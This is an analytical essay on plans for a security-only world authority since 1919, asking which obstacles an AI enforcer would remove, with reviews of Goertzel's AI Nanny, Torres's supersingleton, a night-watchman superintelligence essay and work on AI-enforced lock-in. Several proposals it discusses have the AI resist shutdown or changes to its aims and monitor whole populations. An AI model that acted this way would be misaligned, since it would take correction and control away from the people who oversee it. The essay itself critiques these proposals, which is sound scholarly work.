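# Which Obstacles to World Government Would an AI Enforcer Remove?

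## Plans for a world peacekeeping authority and the five obstacles they met

A security-only world authority is a global body with the power to prevent war and control the most dangerous weapons, but not to govern anything else. Diplomats, lawyers and scientists have proposed such bodies since 1919, most of them in response to a world war or a new weapon, but states have never built one with real power. The failure is usually attributed to five obstacles: national sovereignty, the need for soldiers who would obey a world body, fear of tyranny, gaps in verification, and the vetoes of the great powers.

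An AI enforcer would be an advanced AI system with the power to carry out the authority's task with little or no help from human soldiers and inspectors. It seems that such a system would remove some of the five obstacles and leave others in place, and it may make at least one worse. Determining which obstacles fall into each group requires a careful look at what the planners proposed and what stopped them.

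### What the authority would and would not do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. Most versions include a world legislature. A security-only authority would make and enforce rules on war and weapons but leave taxes, schools, trade and forms of government to states. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta calls such a plan "minimalist". He contrasts it with the "maximalist" world constitution that Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago and other academics drafted in 1948, which aimed for justice as well as peace.

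The two are not sharply distinct. The minimalist plan that Baratta describes also made its charter easier to amend, so that the authority's powers could grow. Even a strictly limited security task can require extensive control over civilian life. American planners in 1946 concluded that nobody could reliably prevent the spread of atomic bombs while nations ran their own uranium mines and reactors, so they wanted an international agency to run those mines and reactors instead.

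The United Nations has nearly the opposite design, with broad purposes and weak powers. Its founders charged it with promoting economic and social advancement as well as peace. It has no army, so the Security Council can use only the forces that members choose to supply. Members keep their own armies and the right to defend themselves. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto enforcement.

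### From the League to the disarmament plans of 1961

Most of the plans rely on collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any aggressor. The idea is much older than the League. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance and jointly go to war against any member who defied its congress.

The Covenant of the League of Nations made a version of this promise worldwide in 1919. A member that went to war in breach of its obligations counted as having attacked all the others, and they had to cut off trade with it at once. But the Council could only recommend what each government should contribute to military action, and most decisions required unanimity.

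In 1945 the founders of the UN tried to fix this. Under Chapter VII of its Charter, the Security Council may order action by air, sea or land, and all members promise to provide forces through special agreements. The members never concluded those agreements, as Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) point out in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*.

More ambitious proposals followed within a year of the atomic bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a study for the US State Department, recommended putting the dangerous stages of atomic energy development under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the UN, *The Baruch Plan*, which added swift punishment for violators.

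Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, wrote the most detailed design. In "World Peace Through World Law" (1958) they redrafted the UN Charter so that states would disarm over ten years, leaving only a world peace force with military weapons.

In September 1961 the two superpowers briefly came surprisingly close, on paper, to a world peacekeeping authority. *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) committed the Soviet Union and the United States to the goal of general disarmament by stages, with a UN peace force. The American government set out its own programme, also with a peace force, in *Freedom From War*. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, described the joint text at the time as "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.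 He saw it as a statement of principles for later talks, so Baratta is too generous in calling it a complete plan. The talks never produced the treaty.

### How the five obstacles did their work

Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority over its own territory and its own use of force. It stopped the first serious proposal for a world force before the League existed. Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister, wanted the League to have either an international force or national contingents under a permanent staff, which would also monitor members' armaments. President Woodrow Wilson answered that Americans would not accept foreign inspection of their military, and the British delegate, Robert Cecil, took the same view. Lopez-Claros and colleagues conclude that the League's strongest supporters dropped the idea mainly because of domestic politics rather than because they thought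 it unsound. Realists, who stress power and survival in international relations, conclude from such cases that states guard their supreme authority too closely to create anything above them. Rousseau had similarly thought Saint-Pierre's scheme perfectly rational but believed that the sovereigns of Europe would never agree to it short of a revolution.

Once a peacekeeping authority exists, it needs soldiers to act. If it has no army of its own, it must borrow troops, who answer to their own governments as well as to the world body. Those governments are reluctant to risk casualties in a distant conflict. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted to enlarge its mission there, but none of the nineteen governments that had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN agreed to send them. Albert Einstein had already argued in 1932 that an international police force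 should not consist of national units dependent on their own governments. The Charter's Military Staff Committee, a panel of the great powers' military chiefs, was supposed to direct UN forces but never did.

Fear of tyranny differs from the other obstacles because it grows as the authority becomes more capable. If a force can defeat any state, nobody can restrain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. In the mid-twentieth century, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that a world government would have to rule by authoritarian means because people across the world lacked the common loyalties that hold a country together. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, doubted that its officials would be impartial. He expected a world government, like any other, to pursue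 its own organisational interests at the expense of states' freedom.

A verification gap is the difference between what a rule forbids and what inspectors can detect. Atomic energy made this gap unusually wide, because much of the work that leads to a power plant also leads to a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Its panel concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. The main reasons were political. Rival nations with the means to make bombs would suspect each other, and suspicion would drive them to cheat.

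Nine years later the problem had grown, since the powers now had stockpiles to hide. "You can't inspect the past," Sohn warned in a talk covered in The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955). He proposed giving a UN police force enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any bombs the big powers had concealed. The proposal was logical but alarming, because it answered doubt about hidden weapons with a more heavily armed authority, which people who feared tyranny did not want. The five obstacles are linked, and a change in one can ease or worsen the others.

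The great-power veto is the most visible of the five obstacles. The UN cannot use force against a permanent member of the Security Council, or against a state that such a member protects, without that member's consent. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic violations. According to *Postdisarmament International Law*, Soviet diplomats held for many years that nothing must stand above the states with a veto. Clark and Sohn abolished the veto in their draft, but the states that hold it would have to approve the amendment.

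### Founding the authority and running it

These obstacles arise at different stages. A founding obstacle is a reason states would not set up the authority, while an operating obstacle is a reason the authority, once set up, would fail to act or would act badly. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel drew this distinction in 1946, when it listed the political difficulties of running an inspection system and noted that getting nations to adopt one was a separate matter.

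The same obstacle can prevent a peacekeeping authority from being founded and weaken it once it is operating. Sovereignty kept Bourgeois's force out of the Covenant, and it would later have led officials to obstruct or threaten inspectors. Gaps in verification let cheats escape, and they also deter governments from signing, because a government that cannot be sure its rivals are disarming has little reason to begin. Baruch told the UN that no country would give up a winning weapon for words alone. The veto allows permanent members to paralyse the Security Council in a crisis and to block reform of the veto itself. Fear of tyranny can prevent an authority from being founded, and the authority may become tyrannical afterwards.

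If the Security Council had possessed a machine force in 1994 that needed no human soldiers, it could have sent help to Rwanda without asking nineteen governments for troops. This would have greatly improved its ability to operate. If Bourgeois had offered Wilson the same force in 1919, it would have made the League more capable but would not by itself have got the treaty signed. Wilson objected to foreign inspection of the American military, and inspection by the League's machines would still have been foreign.

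An AI enforcer might still have helped a little. The American public had more than one reason to stay out of the League, and Facing History & Ourselves' *The League of Nations* stresses a determination never again to join a foreign war. A force without conscripts would directly address that worry. Clark and Sohn also expected states to accept a world authority once somebody showed them a practical way to achieve peace. If they were right, more reliable enforcement would make states more likely to found such an authority. The opposite effect is just as plausible, since a government may refuse to create an enforcer because it would be unable to resist one. Much of the disagreement about AI enforcers is about which effect would be stronger.

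### What an AI enforcer would be

The term "AI enforcer" covers a wide range of designs. The most modest is a monitoring system that advises a council of diplomats. It would compare satellite images, shipping records and power consumption, and alert the council when a plant's activity did not match its declared use. People would still decide how to respond, and soldiers would still have to carry out the decision. This system barely counts as an enforcer, and of the five obstacles it mainly addresses the verification gap.

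In a stronger design, the council still makes the decisions, but machines carry them out. If the council votes for a blockade, for example, uncrewed, AI-controlled ships and aircraft enforce it. The authority no longer depends on borrowed troops, but a single permanent member can still veto the blockade.

States could go further and agree on the rules in advance, then leave the system to apply them. If it detected a forbidden weapon or an army crossing a border, it would act without a vote. Baruch feared that the time between a violation and the necessary response would be too short for debate, which explains the appeal of this arrangement. The veto would no longer affect daily operation, but only because the states that hold it had given it up at the founding, so the same difficulty would arise earlier.

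The most extreme case is a superintelligence with its own forces, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution across almost all tasks. It could design its own sensors and weapons, and might be able to impose its authority on states that had never agreed to it. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel required any control agency to be at least as inventive and well informed as those trying to evade it. A superintelligence would easily meet that standard against human evaders, but a monitoring system might not, especially if the states under inspection had comparable AI.

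As the system takes over more of the work, more depends on its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its makers intended. Misalignment is dangerous even when the task is narrow. A system with the goal of preventing war could crush every political movement that might one day start one, which nobody who signed the treaty would have intended. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes the darkest forecasts about AI as those in which either its objectives diverge from human ones or a superintelligence comes to regard people much as people regard dogs or ants.

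Alignment also doesn't settle who makes the system. Chesterman reports that by 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. A world authority would therefore probably have to get its enforcer from a private company based in a particular country. Even if the system did exactly what its makers intended, it could work against the authority's other members.

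As of late 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Large numbers of them can work together on one problem. Superintelligence, as defined above, does not yet exist. No government or international body has given any AI system the job of keeping peace between states.

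## The view that an AI enforcer would remove the main obstacles

The idea of giving machines this job is older than the technology. In the American film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor named Klaatu lands in Washington with a powerful robot, Gort. In his closing speech, which IMDb reproduces, he says that other planets have formed an organisation for their mutual protection and built a race of robots to police it. The robots patrol in spaceships and act automatically against an aggressor at the first sign of violence. "In matters of aggression, we have given them absolute power over us," Klaatu says, adding that nobody can revoke it. He says the planets live in peace without armies.

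Klaatu's organisation is a security-only authority. He tells the crowd that his people do not care how Earth runs its affairs, as long as it does not spread its violence. He also says that the test of any higher authority is the police force that supports it, and later versions of this view make much the same point. The League and the UN had rules but no reliable police. Robots have no home government to answer to, and Klaatu's act automatically, so no council has to meet and no member can veto the response.

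Earth had no part in this agreement, and Klaatu offers it a choice between joining and obliteration. Huggins (2019), in *The Day The Earth Still Stood*, objects that this amounts to "submit or die". He compares it with massive retaliation, the American policy of the 1950s that threatened a devastating response to any attack, and notes that the policy did nothing for Hungary when the Soviet Union used force there. The objection is fair, but the comparison also helps explain the appeal of robots. Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that Washington would start a nuclear war over Budapest, because the people deciding would have a great deal to lose, whereas they could not have had the same doubt about a machine that always responds.

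### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Sixty years later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar proposal in earnest. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) he suggested building an AI system to keep the planet under control for a limited time, and he returned to the idea in an academic article in 2012. He worried mainly about dangerous technology rather than war between states. He thought that nobody could realistically halt technical progress, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that human institutions would fall further behind in monitoring them. He saw a vastly superhuman AI that reliably shared human values as the ideal solution, but one far beyond the science of the time. He thought a more modest machine could keep order while people worked on it.

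The AI Nanny's "modest" advantage in intelligence over humans would be about as large as humans' advantage over apes. It would draw on worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. It could therefore inspect a suspicious laboratory or shut it down without asking any government for inspectors or troops.

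Goertzel wanted to build limits into the Nanny's goals. It would have a strong inhibition against changing those goals, against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to consider thoughtful people's suggestions that it had misread its instructions. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. If people had not solved the hard problems by then, they could start the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

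Under the majority rule, only a strong majority of humankind could block the Nanny, whereas a single permanent member can veto action by the Security Council. However, the Nanny would not hold a vote, so it would itself have to estimate what that majority would think. Its mandate is also much wider than security. Goertzel wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so his plan is closer to the "maximalist" constitution of 1948 than to Clark and Sohn's.

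Goertzel answered the fear of tyranny by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a law of intelligent systems. If designers build an AI to pursue certain goals, he saw no reason why it would become greedy and replace those goals. This is a real challenge to Waltz's worry about self-interested officials, since the Nanny would have none. Goertzel is less convincing about mistakes. He considered the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw after the launch, when it was too late to undo it, and his whole reply was "Oops." The Nanny's resistance to change would preserve its goals, including any errors in them.

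He conceded that the plan would need a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to come more easily once leaders understood the risks. He thought developers would hesitate to secretly program the Nanny to obey only them, because suspicious rivals might capture and torture them for the password. That is a poor safeguard, since rivals could be just as suspicious of innocent developers. His other suggestion, an open and international development process, is better.

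### Torres's argument from widely available weapons

Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, put the falling cost of destruction at the centre of the case, whereas Goertzel treated it as one premise among several. Torres borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the *Nautilus* article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019). A drone one inch across can carry a gram or two of explosive, enough to kill a person. Three trucks could carry roughly ten million of these drones to New York, and if a tenth of them found a target, three people would have killed a million. Three people could not do this with guns, because a million guns are of little use without a million soldiers to fire them.

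Torres then draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who argued that people give up some freedom to the state in exchange for protection. If anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, states can no longer provide that protection. One response is mass surveillance, such as the "High-tech Panopticon" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which would watch everyone to prevent catastrophes. But corrupt officials could abuse such a system. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), Torres adds that the spread of powerful weapons also undermines states' ability to enforce the law, because an attacker can operate from a country whose government is neither willing nor able to stop them.

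The watcher would therefore have to monitor the whole world, and people would have to be able to trust it with everyone's data. Torres concludes that the only way out that now looks plausible is a "supersingleton", a single worldwide authority run by a friendly superintelligence that governs fairly.

If Torres is right, sovereignty is a weaker obstacle than it was in 1919. Wilson was defending a country that could largely protect its territory on its own. A state that is losing this ability gives up less when it accepts a world authority. On this argument, the enforcer would also have to be an AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel had already rejected inspection alone as a way to control atomic plants, and human inspectors could not watch every workshop that might assemble drones.

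The weakness in Torres's argument is that it arrives at a superintelligent ruler by eliminating the alternatives. If defence keeps up with attack, which the Nautilus article acknowledges is possible, nobody would need such a ruler. Torres also calls the proposal "fantastical". The more limited claim that sovereignty provides less security than it used to needs much less evidence, and it would still help the case for a world authority.

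### A night watchman for the world

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* comes much closer to a security-only authority. An AI alignment researcher wrote the essay after a week at Forethought, a research organisation. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and "night-watchman" comes from political theory. A night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous, protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing more. The essay applies this concept to relations between states. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022 under almost the same name.

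It describes a scenario in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Researchers have more or less solved alignment, but a country that is falling behind might still start a nuclear war rather than let its enemy gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A treaty to build the night watchman together could end the race.

The watchman's main duty would be to prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism. It would leave individual murders and small disputes to national governments, and it would watch the world only as closely as its task required. It would also stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might threaten the peace, either by preventing the training or by auditing the system. The watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow other AI systems to become more capable over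 time. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed in advance.

The essay then adds duties that are harder to call minimal. The watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early and block extortion and other "underhanded" negotiating tactics. One reader replied that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side, and that few nations would want to give them up.

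The essay illustrates peacekeeping with a Russian plan to invade Poland. First, the watchman detects the preparations. This should be easy, according to the essay, and it is hard to see how an army could assemble on a border without a superintelligence noticing. The watchman then tells Russia what it has seen and warns that the invasion will fail because the watchman is far more powerful. A rational government would back down. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone.

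The UN Charter would let Russia veto any Security Council action against the same invasion. Poland and its allies could still fight in self-defence, but the allied governments would have to decide whether to risk their own soldiers against a nuclear power. The watchman would need neither a vote nor troops. It would also be far gentler than Klaatu's robots, which would burn the whole planet. But the essay does not explain how the watchman would destroy weapons with crews inside or beside them, or what it would do about Russia's nuclear missiles. The essay's argument also depends on the watchman being by far the most capable AI in the world.

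According to the essay, some version of the watchman would be acceptable to every major power, protect humanity in the short run, and lock in almost nothing. The protection follows fairly directly from the strength the essay gives the watchman. Critics of concentrated power dispute the claim about lock-in, which depends on the watchman's limited role. People could decide later how to govern themselves, and could even form a world government if they did so without coercion. A consensus of the major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire it. The rules for this would not name the United States or China, in case neither matters much in a hundred years.

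The claim that every major power would accept the watchman matters most for the obstacles to founding a world government. Under the essay's plan, the powers would first negotiate a written statement of its duties, then build the system openly enough to assure each other that nobody had planted a backdoor, a hidden loyalty that ordinary testing may not reveal. The bargaining would be difficult, and China might insist on an exception for Taiwan. But the American states also disagreed about the slave trade and representation in Congress, and they compromised because they all wanted a union.

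This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the thirteen states had just fought a war on the same side, and their compromise over slavery eventually ended in civil war. As a fallback, the essay suggests that if the two powers could not trust a single system, a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. The essay leaves open who would settle a disagreement between the two, so each might in effect hold a veto over the other. The essay's other fallback, if states refused to give the watchman any weapons, is for it to try to prevent wars through diplomacy, which might be useful but would not be enforcement.

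### How rivals could bind themselves

A treaty to build a night watchman would still be a treaty between rivals, and rivals have often broken such promises or avoided making them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest that this treaty could be different because artificial general intelligence (AGI) could help with commitment problems. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from a deal but cannot make it, because each knows that the other may later have a reason to break it.

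Their solution is for the rivals to work out a compromise, jointly design an AI system that embodies it, and give the system enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise against any of them. Finnveden and colleagues describe this as speculative and spend only a few sentences on it, but it is probably the most important argument for the whole view, since it applies to several kinds of promise that earlier peace plans relied on.

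Collective security relies on a promise to defend others. Each member of the League of Nations had to keep this promise when it was hardest to keep, and each could hope that others would bear the burden. With an AI enforcer, governments would bear most of the burden at the start, when they built it, and would have nothing left to decide when an attack came.

Promises to disarm also fail because the rival that disarms first has to depend on the other to follow, even if both would prefer a world without nuclear weapons. An enforcer could destroy both arsenals in small matching steps and protect either side if the other stopped halfway. Clark and Sohn's ten-year programme needed such a guarantor from the first year, when their peace force would still have been new.

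Promises are even harder to trust when one country is gaining strength. A country that expects to be much stronger in ten years cannot convincingly promise not to take advantage of it, and its neighbours may be tempted to attack while they still can. The race to superintelligence is an extreme case, because the winner might never need to keep a promise again. If both sides give power to a joint enforcer before either has won, the eventual winner can no longer choose whether to keep its promise.

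The rivals' promise to build the enforcer honestly is the one promise it cannot guarantee, because they have to make and keep that promise before the enforcer exists.

Simple arithmetic shows how good the enforcer would have to be. Suppose two rivals each value mutual disarmament at 3 and a continued arms race at 1. Secretly keeping its weapons while the other disarms is worth 4 to a rival, and being the only one to disarm is worth 0. Without an enforcer, each does better by keeping its weapons whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

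We can now add an enforcer that catches a cheat with probability p, and assume that the effort of cheating lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.2. If the enforcer only destroys the hidden weapons, a cheat who is caught gets 2.8. The expected payoff from cheating is then 3p + 4(1 − p) − 0.2, or 3.8 − p. Honesty yields 3, so it is the better choice only when p is above 0.8. If the penalty is harsh enough to leave a caught cheat with −0.2, the expected payoff from cheating falls to 3.8 − 4p, and honesty is the better choice whenever p is above 0.2.

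These numbers are invented, but they show why an enforcer with mild penalties needs very good detection. Destroying weapons without hurting anyone could work against a Russian invasion of Poland, which would be hard to hide. It would work less well against a secret bioweapons laboratory, where the watchman would need closer surveillance or harsher penalties. Klaatu's robots could miss many more violations and still deter them, because the penalty was "too terrible to risk".

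Another reader of the night-watchman essay doubted that AI would add much. The reader argued that states can already make strong commitments, for example by agreeing to use nuclear weapons against anyone who breaks a pact, and suspected that they don't because they do not know what they want to commit to. The nuclear example is weak, because human leaders would still have to carry out the threat, as with massive retaliation. The second point is harder to answer, because even a machine that enforced agreements perfectly would not help governments that cannot reach one.

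### Why human institutions failed to last

A government that gives up its army for good also needs to know that the enforcer will still keep to the bargain in fifty years. Human institutions rarely stay the same for that long. Finnveden and colleagues survey the reasons past governments proved unstable and conclude that several might not apply in future.

The most obvious obstacle is foreign intervention. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also destabilise a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, whether or not it used an AI enforcer.

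Automation would address ageing and death more directly. When leaders die, their successors often have other ideas, and Caplan considers this by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg points to a smaller effect, indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. An AI system does not age, and its operators can store copies in many places, so a single accident or assassination could not end it.

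New technology also changes what people value. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to disappear once a society has invented all the major technologies, and perhaps earlier. An AI enforcer would not end it immediately. They expect AGI to greatly speed up social and technological change at first, which is one reason they think people may want more stable institutions.

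An AI enforcer could also change, because it has to keep learning about the world and what it learns might alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a state that people have already tested. Difficult cases could go to fresh copies of the original, or to a vote among several copies with different experience. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift in this way, but they cannot rule out every possible cause.

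An institution whose machines did all its essential work would also no longer depend on human cooperation. This would solve the problem of soldiers who refuse to deploy, but it would remove the people who might refuse a tyrant's orders.

The authority would also have to watch for threats to itself. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI system watching every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost about $7 trillion a year, which is enormous but possible. Finnveden and colleagues doubt the authority would need to go that far. It might be enough to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a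 rival institution, and from leaving for parts of space beyond its control.

### What the case assumes

The case requires a solution to the alignment problem. *A night-watchman ASI* assumes one. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version, because human-level AI would be enough. A system that prevented the use of weapons of mass destruction would not have to judge every borderline case exactly as its makers would. They also argue that the institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban less careful competitors, but this assumes that it is already dominant. Two countries in a race to superintelligence would have little time for such methods. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that designers could specify, and he accepted that building a Nanny would be harder if they did not understand its internal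 workings. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their developers understand them only in part.

The enforcer must also be stronger than every state, including its founders. The night-watchman essay suggests that the founders might supply its first forces. Until the enforcer's forces outmatched the founders' own, any major power could withdraw. Goertzel wanted people to gain some experience with the Nanny before giving it too much power. This is sensible, but it would prolong the period when a major power could withdraw.

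Finally, the states have to agree on what the enforcer should do. Finnveden and colleagues consider coordination a much larger obstacle than cost, and their claim that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. One reader of the night-watchman essay pointed out that the states might have to settle a lot first. War is currently the last resort when negotiations fail. If the enforcer bans war, something else has to replace it, and any major power that expects to do worse under the new arrangement has a reason to refuse from the start. The founders might therefore have to resolve some of their hardest disputes, such as who owns the resources of space, before they could build the enforcer, which was meant to give them time to think.

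## The view that the obstacles were political and would remain

Critics of world government have long argued that the League and the UN were weak because their members did not want them to be strong, so a better police force would have changed little. The French political thinker Raymond Aron (1954), in *Limits to the Powers of the United Nations*, thought that people who blamed the UN's impotence on the veto were taking "the effect for the cause". The great powers insisted on a veto because they would not let anyone coerce them, and removing it from the Charter would not make them more willing. An AI enforcer that made coercion easier would not make them more willing either, and might give them more reason to refuse.

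### Niebuhr on force and community

Reinhold Niebuhr developed the fullest version of this argument over several years. Niebuhr (1942) complained that idealists imagined a world federation with its own police without asking where its power would come from. According to Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr argued in 1946 that a people must already hold together before they can make a contract to govern themselves. He set out the whole case in "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949).

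Niebuhr argued in 1949 that most people obey a government because they respect its authority, and that the police use force only against the few who don't. That respect grows out of a community with a common history and common loyalties, which no constitution can produce on demand. The world as a whole has very little such community. Niebuhr concluded that a world government created by decree would get little respect, and that its police could not hold together a community that did not exist. He granted that trade, a sense of common humanity and the fear of atomic war drew people together a little. But he observed that peoples had often united against a common enemy and never simply because they feared each other.

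Niebuhr's one exception was that a tyrant can impose a government on people who have no community. Human police depend on willing obedience because they are few and need recruits, witnesses and taxpayers. A superintelligence with its own forces would need hardly any of these, so the exception matters a great deal for an AI enforcer. Such an enforcer could keep Russia out of Poland even if neither Russians nor Poles felt any loyalty to it.

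So Niebuhr could be right that force cannot create a community, and such an enforcer could still operate without one. His argument is much stronger at the founding, when governments that don't trust each other much would have to choose to build the enforcer. An enforcer built without their agreement would fall under his exception.

### Two essays on a world police force

By 1963 the question had become practical for Western governments. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, had said in early 1960 that general disarmament would require a world authority with its own forces, which would grow until no state could challenge them. In *International Force*, Bloomfield (1963) collected essays on what this would involve. In the *Foreword* he described the policy as limited world government "without labeling it that", and suspected that its proposers had not fully understood its implications.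 They had left open, among other questions, what kind of political world such a force could work in.

Hans Morgenthau, whose textbook *Politics Among Nations* had taught realism to a generation of students, argued in *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963) that any police force must be both reliable and effective. It is reliable if it is loyal to the political authorities and shares their ideas of law and justice. It is effective if it is strong enough to deal with the part of the population that is likely to break the law. A national police force can usually manage both, because it serves one government and faces scattered criminals. A world force would probably fail on both counts, because it would serve governments that disagree about justice and the lawbreaker might be a great power.

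Morgenthau's notes cite histories of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states, and of Frederick the Great of Prussia. The Empire's war against Frederick is a good test of the two requirements. In 1756 Frederick invaded Saxony, and the Empire's assembly voted to raise an army against him for breaking the peace. The contingents the princes sent varied widely in quality, and some of the Protestant soldiers preferred Frederick to the Catholic emperor. At Rossbach in November 1757, Frederick routed this army and its French allies with about half as many men.

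A machine army could have been strong enough to beat Frederick, and none of its units would have sympathised with him. But the emperor's family ruled Austria, which wanted to recover the province of Silesia from Prussia. Frederick had good reason to see the imperial army as Austria's instrument, and perfectly obedient machines would have served Austria better than the princes' soldiers did. Morgenthau's test of reliability assumes that the authorities share an idea of justice for the police to follow. The Empire's authorities had no such shared idea, and a better army could not have given them one.

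Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, thought it futile to predict whether states would create an international force. In *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (Hoffmann, 1963), he asked instead what kinds of force would be compatible with the international system of the time. He agreed with his colleague Inis Claude that a world government facing rebels would be much like a national government facing a minority, and would rarely have the easier job of arresting individual troublemakers. He also expected states to put their alliances first. He could imagine the United States supporting UN troops who stood between the two sides in Angola, but not a collective security expedition against an American ally. He therefore concluded that ambitious, explicit agreements would be neither possible nor successful until the international system had begun to change radically.

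Hoffmann agreed with supporters of arms control that the world needed it, but disagreed about timing. He also saw an advantage in informal restraint. A law is like a plate-glass window, he wrote, because "breaking it makes noise and brings out the police", whereas a stone thrown across an open field attracts less attention. He thought the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis confirmed his analysis. It later emerged that President Kennedy had ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, an arrangement that depended on both sides keeping quiet. An AI enforcer that detected every violation and always responded would improve deterrence, but governments would lose some of the quiet ways in which they now back down.

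*The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* (Scheuerman, 2010) shows that these realists considered a world state desirable in the long run, provided that reformers could build a "supranational society" along with it. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008), Niebuhr and Morgenthau had both decided by about 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. They still had no way to create one. An AI enforcer might provide a world state's power, but it would not create the society that these realists thought must accompany it.

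### The federalist reply

World federalists thought the realists had the order wrong. An essay in VQR, an American literary quarterly, describes the dispute as being about whether formal institutions must wait for "social tissue" to develop.

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that a shared law has to come first and trust between peoples can follow. He claimed that wars break out wherever sovereign groups come into contact, and stop when a higher law covers them all. Barons, for example, fought each other until kings took away their power to make war. In his view, people cannot learn to trust their neighbours while each side has to arm against the other.

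The federalists also attributed the League's weakness to its being a confederation. Time's *Freedom from Attack* describes a confederation's strength as "entirely borrowed" from its members, who can ask for it back. A world government would need the power to tax, jail and protect people directly. Clark and Sohn similarly wanted their disarmament law to bind individuals, so that the authority could arrest an official who hid a bomb instead of going to war with the official's country.

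The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another supporter of world government, believed that history supported the federalists. *Russell's View of Life Without World Government* quotes his observation that some sort of government has almost always come first, and attempts to make it compatible with personal liberty later. This is broadly true, but many of those early governments began with conquest. Russell's examples therefore overlap with Niebuhr's exception for tyrants and give little support to a plan like Clark and Sohn's, which states would have to join voluntarily.

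An AI enforcer would solve the federalists' problem of relying on member states for force, but it might do less for their hope that law would form a community. Citizens of a federation vote, pay taxes and sit on juries, and may in time come to see its government as theirs. Machines that kept the peace without anyone's help would give people nothing comparable to do. Peacekeeping can save many lives without uniting the two sides. UN troops have patrolled Cyprus since 1964, and a ceasefire has largely held since 1974, but the island remains divided.

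### Whether the American founding is a precedent

Both sides have appealed to the founding of the United States. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* cites it as evidence that rivals can compromise and as a model for how countries living under the watchman might later form a world government.

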